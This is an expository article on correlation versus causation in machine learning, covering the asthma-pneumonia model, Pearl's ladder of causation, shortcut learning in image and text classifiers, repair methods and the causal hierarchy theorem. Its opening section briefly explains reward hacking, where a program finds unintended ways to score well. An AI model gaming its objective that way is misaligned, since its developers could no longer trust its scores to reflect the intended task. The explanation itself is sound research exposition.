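# Correlation and causal understanding in machine learning: what pattern-recognising systems learn, and why they exploit gaps in their constraints

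## Prediction, cause and effect, and how machines are trained

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program derives its rules from data, or from trial and error, instead of receiving them from a programmer. The program primarily learns correlations, which are statistical links between two things that make one useful for predicting the other. Sometimes the link exists because one thing causes the other, but often there is another reason. This hardly matters for pure prediction, but it starts to matter when somebody acts on the prediction or when conditions change.

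The distinction also matters for a second problem, which researchers call reward hacking. A program that searches for a high score tends to find ways of scoring well that its designers did not intend and forgot to rule out. Searching for a high score is itself a way of acting on the world, so a score that was correlated with the designers' aims before the program started optimising it may stop being correlated with them afterwards.

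### A model that rated asthma as protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers. A less accurate system produced readable if-then rules. According to one of these rules, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients.

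The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports their explanation that asthmatics notice trouble with their breathing early and hospitals then treat them as urgent cases, often in intensive care, which works so well that fewer of them die. This was an informed judgement, and none of the 46 features in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed covers patients' care after admission.

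The rule matched the records, but a hospital that used it to decide admissions would have endangered asthmatics by sending them home without the treatment that kept their death rate low. The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients because they assumed the networks had picked up the asthma pattern too, and they couldn't tell what else the networks had picked up. They preferred logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. It had also linked asthma to lower risk, but a person could find that weight and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to data on 14,199 of the patients. It again linked asthma to lower risk, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed.

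Whether such a model is wrong depends on its use. Caruana points out that an insurer deciding how much money to set aside should want the low figure for asthmatics, because the insurer will not change anyone's treatment. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, object to correcting the model by hand. The model estimated how likely a patient was to survive with usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. The original researchers had openly assumed that the two probabilities would be close for low-risk patients, but they were not close for asthmatics. The objection seems right, because whoever flips the sign of the asthma weight is adding causal knowledge that the data did not contain. They will have to add more such knowledge to correct the weight for chest pain and any similar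 problems nobody has noticed yet.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

A doctor could ask three different questions about an asthmatic with pneumonia. How likely is she to die, given the records of similar patients? How likely is she to die if the hospital sends her home? If she went to intensive care and lived, would she have died if the hospital had sent her home instead?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted such questions into three levels, which he and Mackenzie call the ladder of causation in *The Book of Why* (2018).

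*Association* concerns what is likely given what one observes, written P(Y | X), the probability of Y given X. The pneumonia models estimated P(death | asthma) with hospitals behaving as they usually did.

*Intervention* concerns what happens if somebody acts. It is written P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y when someone sets X from outside, regardless of what would normally determine X. The hospital needed P(death | do(send home), asthma), the probability that a patient with asthma would die if sent home.

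*Counterfactuals* describe what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. No experiment can test them directly, because a patient who went to intensive care cannot go back and stay at home instead.

For many purposes the first level is enough. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, give the example of diagnosing Alzheimer's disease early from brain scans. A statistical model is enough for this, since the task is only to tell who has the disease, but choosing which brain region to stimulate to slow the disease requires a causal model. Similarly, *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) notes that the number of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, though changing the number of storks would not change the birth rate.

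### Diagrams, confounders and equations

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. The asthma case needs three variables and three arrows:

- asthma → intensive care (asthmatics are more likely to get it)
- intensive care → death (it makes death less likely)
- asthma → death (the disease itself makes death more likely)

In the records, asthma affects the risk of death in two ways. It is harmful in itself, but it also influences the care a patient gets, and this protective effect was the stronger of the two. Under a policy of sending everyone home, asthma no longer influences care, so only the harmful effect remains.

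The same diagram contains a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. Here, asthma is a cause of both intensive care and death. Anyone who compared death rates with and without intensive care without accounting for asthma would underestimate the benefit of the care, because it goes to people who were in more danger to begin with.

This happens in models that doctors could use today. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) examines a model of heart disease and stroke based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%, but she should not stop taking her pills. The likely confounder is earlier high blood pressure, which the model leaves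 out. It led doctors to prescribe the drug and also damaged patients' arteries.

Confounding is one of several sources of correlation. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) sets out the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that when two variables are statistically dependent, either one causes the other or a third causes both. Van Geloven and colleagues add that the way people enter the data can also create a correlation. Suppose a covid-19 app attracts people who exercise little and people with symptoms. Among its users, those who exercise a lot will be infected more often than the others, even though exercise doesn't cause infection.

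A structural causal model expresses the diagram as equations, one for each variable. Each equation computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and from background factors outside the model. The model also includes a probability distribution for the background factors. The intervention do(X = x) means replacing the equation for X with the fixed value x and leaving every other equation unchanged.

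*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) includes an invented example in which the answers at the three levels are very different. A quarter of the population has natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant people develop high blood pressure, and 95% of them do. Doctors give a drug to 90% of the patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the others. All resistant patients who take the drug survive, and all non-resistant patients who take it die. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of non-resistant patients survive.

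| Level | Question | Notation (X = drug, Y = survival) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | How many survive among those who took the drug, and among those who did not? | P(Y = 1 \| X = 1) and P(Y = 1 \| X = 0) | 74% and 32% |
| Intervention | How many would survive if everyone took it, and if nobody did? | P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 1)) and P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 0)) | 25% and 40% |
| Counterfactual | Of those who went without it and died, how many would it have saved? | P(Y₍X=1₎ = 1 \| X = 0, Y = 0) | 2% |

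The drug would kill more people than it saved if everyone took it, even though it looks excellent in the records. It looks excellent because about 74% of the people who take it are resistant, compared with 25% of the population, and hardly any of those who don't take it are. Anyone with the equations could calculate all of these figures, but researchers rarely have the equations, and Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at the next.

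### What training adjusts

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, such as the weights in logistic regression. To train the model, a program feeds it an example, compares its prediction with the known outcome, and computes the error, called the loss. The program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over the whole set of examples, usually many times. This is called supervised learning because each example comes with the right answer. Large neural networks learn the same way as small ones, but with billions of parameters, where a logistic regression might have fifty.

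The loss depends on the prediction and the outcome, not on why a pattern holds. Lasko and colleagues point out that the algorithm also has no information about what people intend it to learn. If asthmatics died less often in the records, a negative weight on asthma lowers the loss, so training will produce one.

Training can even count against the causally correct answer. Weichwald and Peters describe a structural causal model with three equations:

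Z₂ = N₂
Z₁ = Z₂ + N₁
Z₃ = Z₁ + 5·Z₂ + N₃

Each N is independent random noise with variance 1. If someone raises Z₁ by one unit from outside, Z₃ goes up by one unit. But suppose a program learns to predict Z₃ from Z₁ alone. The variances and covariances of these variables give a slope of 3.5 for the straight line with the smallest average squared error, because a high Z₁ usually comes with a high Z₂, which has a large effect of its own on Z₃. That line has an average squared error of 13.5, compared with 26 for a line with the causally correct slope of 1. A training procedure that compared the two by this measure would reject the causally correct line, and the line it kept would predict better as long as nobody changed Z₁ from outside.

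Language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin with the same procedure applied to text. A program splits a huge collection of documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, so a confident wrong guess produces a large loss. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is the next token in the text. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good replies, and with rewards for answers that people prefer or that pass a program's checks. The first and longest stage is association, because the model learns the probability of the next token given the earlier ones. This association is unusual, though, because much of the text was written by people describing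 what they did and what happened as a result.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot arm, observes its situation, picks an action, and then receives a number called the reward. The rule it uses to pick actions is called its policy. Training changes the policy so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely, and other actions less likely. The aim is the highest total reward over time, so an action can be worth taking for what it makes possible later. The agent also has to try actions whose results it does not yet know, or it will never find better ones.

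Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning on the level of intervention, because the agent produces its own data by acting, and supervised learning on the level of association. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) defines the value of a policy as the expected utility under the intervention do(D = π), where D is the decision and π the policy. Prediction tasks take the same form in the paper, except that the decision is only a guess and does not influence the thing guessed. Developers train classifiers on that assumption. The pneumonia project would have violated it as soon as it was put into use, because the plan was to use the guess to decide which patients were admitted to hospital.

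### What counts as causal understanding

A system has "causal understanding", in the testable sense used here, to the extent that it gives right answers about interventions and counterfactuals, including ones absent from its training. This fits an old idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes as common sense, that causal relationships are the ones people can potentially use to manipulate things.

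Pearl (2021), in *Turing Award Lecture*, proposes a small version of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, in which the examiner tells the machine a simple story and asks about causes. In Pearl's story, a pavement may be wet because of rain or a sprinkler. If the pavement is slippery and the sprinkler turns out to be off, rain becomes more likely. If somebody turns the sprinkler on, the chance of rain does not change. If the sprinkler is on and the pavement is wet, the pavement would probably have been dry with the sprinkler off, because a running sprinkler suggests a dry season.

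Some philosophers set a stricter standard for "understanding". John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by looking them up in a rule book. The person could answer perfectly without understanding anything. Pearl replies that no such book could exist, because there are too many possible questions. Even for ten yes-or-no variables, a table covering observations, actions and counterfactuals would need about a billion entries. Answering without such a table requires using the structure of the subject, which is what Pearl means by understanding.

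The reply works better for large subjects than for small ones, since a billion entries fit on an ordinary laptop. A language model has also been trained on many stories about sprinklers, including Pearl's own. In *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, the philosopher Justin Tiehen considers the worry that a language model could pass the test without grasping interventions or counterfactuals at all, in which case the test would be flawed. No set of answers will settle the part of that worry about whether the model understands inwardly, but an examiner can deal with memorised answers by asking about interventions that no text has described.

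## Why training settles on shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that works on a system's training data but misses the intended task, so it fails when the cases change. The low risk score for asthmatics was an example. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that several research communities study this problem under different names. One name, the Clever Hans effect, comes from a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic questions but was responding to signals unrelated to the task. Many rules can fit the same training data about equally well, and the way training works largely explains why it so often ends with the wrong one.

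### How an easy feature crowds out a harder one

Suppose a program learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with equal numbers of each. In 95% of the training pictures the background matches the bird, with waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. A rule that reads only the background scores 95% on these pictures. If background and bird are unrelated, the same rule scores 50%, no better than chance. If the background mismatches the bird in 95% of pictures, it scores 5%. A rule that looks at the bird and is right 90% of the time would score 90% in all three situations, but training compares the rules only in the first, where the background rule scores higher.

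A network can remove about 71% of its loss by using only the background. Before training, it gives each kind of bird a probability of 50%, and the average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer) is 0.69. A network that uses only the background, and gives 95% to the bird that usually appears with it, has an average loss of 0.20.

The background is also easier to learn. A network may need little more than colour to tell water from land, but to tell the birds apart it has to recognise the shapes of beaks and feet in many poses. Researchers call the tendency to fit easy features and neglect complicated ones simplicity bias. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, when the shortcut was the brightness of the background, networks relied on it almost entirely and got only 1.8% of new images right in the group where it misled them most. When the shortcut was a person's gender,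 which a network has to infer from features such as hairstyle, chin and make-up, they got 38.2% right in the equivalent group. The intended features also differed, so the gap may not be due entirely to how easy each shortcut was to learn.

Once a network has the easy feature, there is less error left to drive learning of the hard one. With this kind of loss, each example pulls on the parameters in proportion to the probability the network gives to the wrong answer. At the start, that is 0.5 for every picture. For the network that relies on the background, it is 0.05 for a picture with a matching background and 0.95 for a picture with the wrong one. Weighted by how common the pictures are, the total pull towards learning about the bird is

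0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095,

which is less than a fifth of what it was. If the background matched in 99% of pictures, the pull would fall to 4% of its starting value. For the background itself, the two terms act in opposite directions and cancel, so the network's reliance on it stays where it is.

About three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the few pictures with the wrong background. A large network can lower this loss by memorising those pictures instead of learning to look at the birds. Delzer and Bender trained networks on sets of about 800 images, most with only eight images in each group that went against the shortcut. In seven of their nine experiments, the network got every training image right, including the exceptions. On new images, its accuracy in the worst group was between 1% and 42%.

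### A network that provably learns the shortcut first

This account is informal, and large networks are too complicated for anyone to check it by calculation. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a version of it for a small network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*.

Every input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function, a hard feature because neither number on its own gives any information about the label. The third number, the shortcut, equals the label in most examples and its opposite in a small share λ of them, called the minority. The other numbers are random noise.

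The network has two layers. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The second layer multiplies each neuron's output by another weight and averages the results. The sign of the average is the prediction. Training adjusts both layers at once, in small steps, each using a fresh batch of examples.

A neuron's weight on the third number lowers the loss if it has the same sign as the label the neuron's output counts towards, +1 or −1. The starting weights are random, so some have the wrong sign, and training pushes these through zero in a very short first phase.

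Next, the weight on the shortcut, w, grows exponentially. It grows by about η(|w| + θ) per step, where η is the learning rate (the size of the steps) and θ is the size of the starting weights. The part of the neuron that responds to XOR also grows exponentially, but its constant term is smaller by a factor of roughly √d, where d is how many numbers each input contains. If d is 10,000, that is a factor of 100. This is because a neuron's output is a straight line on either side of zero, and no straight line can represent XOR. A neuron therefore learns about XOR only from inputs where the first two numbers decide whether it switches on, and these are rare when each input contains thousands of noisy numbers. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction on almost every input is the third number.

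The last phase takes up most of the training. The network is now confidently right on the majority and confidently wrong on the minority, by a margin of about w² in each case. The pull of a majority example shrinks like e^(−w²), so the shortcut grows more slowly. The XOR feature's growth slows even more, because majority examples now hardly pull on it and the weight on the third number is so large that this number alone almost always determines whether a neuron switches on. Minority examples still pull hard, but under the theorem's assumptions there are too few to matter.

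The theorem states that as d grows, accuracy on the majority approaches 100% and accuracy on the minority approaches zero. This happens with about as much data as the same network needs to learn XOR when there is no shortcut.

The most important assumption is that λ shrinks faster than 1/log(d), so the minority's share must approach zero as the inputs get longer. Only the last phase needs this assumption. LaBonte and Muthukumar also studied the case where the minority keeps a fixed share, and the outcome is better. The weight on the shortcut levels off once the network's confidence matches the shortcut's reliability, as it did in the bird example, while the XOR feature keeps growing. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten neurons, several neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps if the minority was large enough. The network never unlearned the shortcut, and ended up with some neurons for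 it and others for XOR.

For a simplified model of a single neuron, they derive the rate at which the XOR feature grows in this situation:

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This gives about 0.28 for a minority of 5%, 0.09 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%. The intended feature therefore grows about twenty times more slowly at 0.1% than at 5%. So a shortcut may only delay the intended feature, though the delay can be longer than anyone is willing to train. In the analysis, the network also trains on new examples at every step, so it has nothing to memorise. In real training, it goes through the same few exceptions hundreds of times and may memorise them long before it learns the intended feature.

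### Which layers pick up the shortcut

Practical networks have many layers, and the right repair depends on whether the intended feature is missing from all of them or only unused at the end. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, divided four kinds of image network into six blocks of layers each. They trained two copies of a network side by side, one on pictures with a shortcut and one on clean pictures. In further runs, the copies shared some of their blocks, while the remaining blocks of one copy learned from the other kind of data. They compared the errors of these hybrids on clean test pictures to work out how much each part of the network contributed to the damage.

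ResNet-18, a common network, misclassified 2.1% of the clean bird pictures after clean training. Its error rate rose to 8.5% when the researchers gave 15 of every 16 training pictures a matching background, and to 18.2% when they gave 127 of every 128 one.

The earlier blocks mainly encoded the shortcut, which made the later ones more likely to rely on it, so no single block was responsible. Where this happened depended on the shortcut. In several of the networks, early or middle blocks encoded a small watermark in the corner of a picture, while a link between gender and hair colour appeared mostly in the last block before the final layer.

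The networks lost the intended feature mainly in their later blocks, and the final layer accounted for most of that loss. With the more frequent shortcuts, training only the final layer on clean pictures removed between 67% and 88% of the extra error. Most of the information about the bird therefore remained in the layers below, but the final layer was not using it. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which may partly explain why so much of the intended feature survived.

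### X-rays from different hospitals, and birds on the wrong background

An early field case again involved pneumonia, this time in images. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in an Indiana network. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

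A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospital systems combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also scored lower when each of the two systems was tested separately, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Much of the 0.931 must therefore have come from telling the two systems apart. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital system scored 0.861, and another network could identify the hospital system from the image more than 99.9% of the time.

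The Indiana figure is uncertain because that data included only 39 cases of pneumonia. A second experiment by Zech and colleagues is more convincing, since it changed the suspected cause and kept other things the same. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When the rate was 5% at both sites, the network did about as well on the Indiana data as on data from the two training sites. When the rate was 9% at one site and 1% at the other, the network did better on data from those sites but not on the Indiana data.

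Researchers quickly built many more such networks during the covid-19 pandemic. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined recent systems that seemed to detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. They found that the systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of illness and failed in new hospitals. They attributed this to the way researchers had gathered the training data, which they described as nearly ideal for producing shortcuts. They also warned that testing a system on data from elsewhere is not enough to rule out shortcuts. Such data can contain the same shortcut as the training data.

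Later work supports the point about data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a search for specific shortcuts in collections of covid X-rays. In COVIDx, an early public collection from computer scientists, an image's sharpness and contrast helped predict whether the patient had covid. Three collections curated by medical professionals did not have this problem. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically usable imaging models, and attributes this in large part to shortcut learning. Its examples include models relying on the patient's position or on text printed on the image.

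It is hard to know what else differs between two sets of hospital images, so researchers also use artificial tests in which they control the shortcut. Waterbirds is a standard test with the same proportions as the example above. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. Each combination of bird and background forms one of four groups, and researchers report the accuracy in the worst group as well as the average. A rule that uses only the background would have an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

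Dharmasiri and colleagues trained classifiers on smaller and smaller random samples of Waterbirds. Average accuracy stayed high even for very small samples, which on its own would suggest that most of the data was unnecessary, but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. A random sample has about the same proportion of exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, as the full set, so the likely problem is that there are too few of them. A classifier can easily memorise a handful of these images, and they show little of what waterbirds have in common.

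### Finding a shortcut nobody has named

In Waterbirds, the researchers know what the shortcut is, but in practice someone has to find it first. Delzer and Bender tested how well a method called Spectral Relevance Analysis does this. For each image, the method maps the regions that contributed most to the network's output, and then it clusters images with similar maps. If half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset are red and all other digits are white, the method finds one cluster of zeros that the network recognises by colour and another that it recognises by shape.

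The method worked almost perfectly when the shortcut was the brightness of the background. When the shortcut was gender, it produced no usable clusters. When it was a watermark that was fainter in some pictures than in others, only 20% of the images the method assigned to one of the minority groups belonged there. In microscope images of tissue, the planted shortcut was a difference in colour between two hospitals, but the method sometimes picked out a black bar that covered part of a few images. The bar happened to appear only on healthy tissue, so the method had still found a real correlation.

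Automatic clustering almost never gave usable results, and Delzer and Bender usually had to draw the clusters by hand after trying many settings. They knew what the shortcut was, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have got the same results.

Text is easier in one respect, because a program can describe a pattern exactly and an editor can remove it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses this to test whether a classifier relies on a pattern or the pattern is merely present in its training data. One of the tasks is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data for this task, a contradiction is more likely when the word "never" appears (odds ratio 2.86).

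Their system first prompts a language model to suggest surface patterns of this kind and write a line of code to check for each one. Statistical tests then keep the patterns that reliably occur with a particular label. Finally, a language model edits the sentences to remove the pattern without changing how the two sentences relate, and the system measures whether the classifier's prediction changes. This last step intervenes on the input, and its results differed from those of the statistical tests. Of ten patterns in the same training data, the classifier BERT relied on nine, while the closely related RoBERTa relied on six. In a separate test on film reviews and similar texts, the system found that the classifier relied on none of the patterns that correlated with the labels.

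### Repairs that use subgroups or retraining

If developers know which training examples go against the shortcut, they can give those examples more weight. Group-robust training, or Group DRO, divides the data into groups by label and shortcut, such as the four groups in Waterbirds, and tries to minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. It gives each group a weight and raises that weight while the group's loss is high. Developers also have to keep the network's parameters small or stop training early, because otherwise the network can lower the loss on the small groups by memorising them.

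Just Train Twice does not need group labels for the training examples. Developers train one network in the ordinary way, note which examples it gets wrong, and train a second network with more weight on those examples. The method assumes that the first network learns the shortcut before the intended feature, so that its mistakes are mostly exceptions to the shortcut. The XOR analysis supports this assumption, provided the first network trains until the shortcut dominates. Before then, its mistakes will not single out the minority examples.

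Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, retrains only a network's final layer, using a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. It assumes that the lower layers still contain the intended feature. Tsoy and Konstantinov's measurements and the separate neurons in the XOR simulations both suggest that they often do. Other methods look for features that remain predictive across several environments, such as different hospitals.

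Delzer and Bender compared group-robust training and last-layer retraining with newer methods that use explanations of a network's decisions. One of these finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the shortcut, and adds a penalty to the loss if the output is sensitive to that direction. Another, called counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses an image generator to change a picture just enough to reverse the network's decision. A teacher then checks the new picture. In a smile-detection task, for example, if the person is still not smiling and only the watermark has become bolder, the new picture goes into the training set with the original picture's label. This gives the training set more exceptions to the shortcut, of which it previously had few or none.

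The researchers made the test hard on purpose. They used the follicle images as they were, but in the other image sets each minority group had only eight images for training and two for choosing between versions of the repaired network. In the first four rows of the table, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of the training images. The figures are percentage accuracies on new images, averaged over the four groups. Repairs that need group labels were given the correct ones.

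| Task (shortcut) | Before repair | Last-layer retraining | Group-robust training | Penalty on the shortcut | Counterfactual pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colours) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
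| Maturity of ovarian follicles (size) | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Counterfactual pictures gave the best result in six of the nine experiments and the second best in two more. This is less impressive than it looks because the teacher, a network standing in for a human expert, had learned from a balanced version of the data, which gave this method information the others did not have. Bender is also one of the method's developers. In the ninth experiment, on a second version of the tissue images, counterfactual pictures brought no improvement, and last-layer retraining did best.

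Last-layer retraining did poorly elsewhere because it had only 32 images to learn from, eight per group, and in most cases the network had already memorised all of them. There was almost no loss left to reduce, so retraining changed almost nothing. The method's developers recommend using images the network was not trained on, but Delzer and Bender decided against this to give every method the same data. The follicle dataset had 93 images per group, and the network still got some of them wrong. Retraining there raised accuracy by ten points.

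Without correct group labels, the repairs usually did worse. In four of the nine experiments, Spectral Relevance Analysis did not produce labels good enough to test the repairs with. On the follicles, last-layer retraining reached 76.1% with the labels it produced, compared with 82.7% with correct ones. Even with correct labels, two images per minority group were too few to choose reliably between versions of the network, because a version could get both right by luck.

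The results for text are more encouraging. Ravuru and Srivastava used their lines of code to sort training examples into groups automatically, then retrained the last layer. In a test on recognising toxic online comments, this matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy that researchers had achieved with hand-labelled groups. Their search also found surface patterns in data for reward models, which score language models' answers and can come to favour long ones.

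All this helps with shortcuts that a person or program has identified. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen with shortcuts that nobody has identified. It proves that in any division of a population into groups, there is at least one group that developers cannot safely leave out. If they leave it out, either ordinary training was already optimal for the remaining groups, or group-robust training can produce a model that is worse for the missing group than ordinary training. The proof does not establish that every missing group suffers, but developers cannot know which ones will.

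Gourabathina and colleagues also note that Just Train Twice needs group labels, because developers use them to choose its settings and decide when to stop training. Without them, it did substantially worse than ordinary training for the worst-off group in a registry of heart patients. Their own method adds a small correction to a finished network, based on the examples where the network gave the right answer a low probability. This raised worst-group accuracy on intensive-care records by 6.1 points from 72.1% without group labels, but by only 0.9 points on the heart registry.

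### Is a shortcut really a mistake?

A shortcut is arguably a fault only relative to what people wanted. The network in the bird example did what training rewards, and nothing in its data marks the bird as more important than the water. Some evidence supports this view. Someone ranking a mixed group of patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH by pneumonia risk should consider where they came from, since that alone gives an AUC of 0.861. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that when the shortcut always held, networks whose lower layers had learned from clean pictures made more errors than shortcut-trained ones. Avoiding a shortcut can therefore reduce accuracy if conditions never change, as it would for the insurer who wants the low figure for asthmatics.

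The objection is right that training has no standard other than the loss, but once people have decided where they will use a model, they can measure the fault as a drop in accuracy there. A doctor at Mount Sinai sees only Mount Sinai patients, so the part of the score that depends on the hospital is the same for all of them and cannot help her decide whom to treat first. For her patients, the pooled network's AUC is 0.805, whatever it was on the mixed group. Similarly, anyone can paste the same duck onto a forest background and check whether the output changes. If it does, the network has made an error, because people decided that the label should refer to the bird.

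The objection does imply that training needs some source of information about what people want. That source can be group labels, a teacher who judges altered pictures, or a doctor who knows why asthmatics survive. Methods that use no group labels have to make an assumption instead, usually that the examples a network gets wrong are the ones people care about, though some of those examples may just be mislabelled.

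## What observational data cannot settle, and what extra information can

Observational data comes from watching a system without intervening in it. Some causal questions stay open however much of this data there is, and answering them would require information from outside the training data even if training methods improved.

### Two variables that agree 80% of the time

Suppose X and Y are yes-or-no variables, and a very large dataset contains these shares of cases:

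| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The variables agree in 80% of cases, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.8. At least three causal models produce exactly these shares:

- X causes Y. X is a fair coin flip, and Y copies X with an error rate of 20%.
- Y causes X. Y is the coin flip, and X is the copy.
- A hidden factor causes both. The hidden factor is the coin flip, and X and Y each copy it with an error rate of about 11%.

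If someone sets X to 1, the first model gives P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8. The other two give 0.5, because in them X has no effect on Y. More data of the same kind would measure the four shares more precisely, but it could not distinguish the models, because all three predict the same shares. A few dozen trials in which someone sets X would show whether this probability is 0.8 or 0.5. To tell the second model from the third, someone would have to set Y as well.

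If X may affect Y and a hidden factor may affect both, the data shows only that setting X to 1 would make the probability that Y is 1 between 0.4 and 0.9. A larger sample cannot narrow that range. In half of all cases X was already 1, so setting it to 1 changes nothing, and these cases contribute 0.4 to the probability. In the other half, nobody saw what Y would have been with X at 1, so these cases could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5.

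Measuring more variables can help. If X affects Y only through a third variable Z, then X and Y are correlated overall but not among cases with the same value of Z. Causal discovery algorithms search data for patterns like this one. But the same pattern appears if Y affects X through Z, or if Z causes both, so the algorithms usually return several causal diagrams that fit the data equally well. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that, for one family of models with n variables, the information still needed to answer questions about interventions grows in proportion to n², even with infinite observational data.

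### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this is the normal situation. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns structural causal models with the same observed variables. For a given model, a higher level of the ladder of causation "collapses" to a lower one if every model that matches it on all lower-level questions also matches it on all higher-level ones. Lower-level data would then be enough to answer every higher-level question. Under the theorem, the models for which any such collapse occurs form a set of measure zero.

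"Almost all" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of having a collapse, although models with a collapse exist. For the step from observation to intervention, there are no such exceptions. Whatever the true model is, another model produces the same observational data but gives different answers about interventions.

Experiments leave questions open too. Suppose a randomised trial finds that half of the patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it. The treatment may do nothing for anybody, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half. Both possibilities predict the same trial results, so the trial alone cannot show whether a treated patient who died would have lived without the treatment.

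The theorem implies that at least one question at the next level stays open, but not that every question does. It also applies only to data on its own. An assumption about the causal structure rules out many of the rival models, and the remaining ones may all give the same answer to the question of interest.

Making a neural network larger does not ensure that it finds the right causal model from observational data, because a more expressive network can also represent wrong models that fit the data equally well. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines a neural causal model as a structural causal model whose equations are neural networks. It proves that for any structural causal model whose variables take finitely many values, some neural causal model matches it at all three levels. It also proves that the hierarchy theorem still holds, so for almost every system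 there are neural causal models that reproduce the observational data perfectly but give wrong answers at the next level.

Their solution is to supply a causal diagram. The algorithm fits two networks to the data, both consistent with the diagram, and makes the effect as large as possible in one and as small as possible in the other. If the two values are equal, the diagram and the data together determine the effect. In the 80% example, if the diagram has a single arrow from X to Y, the effect is 0.8 in both networks. If the diagram also allows a hidden common cause, the two values are 0.9 and 0.4.

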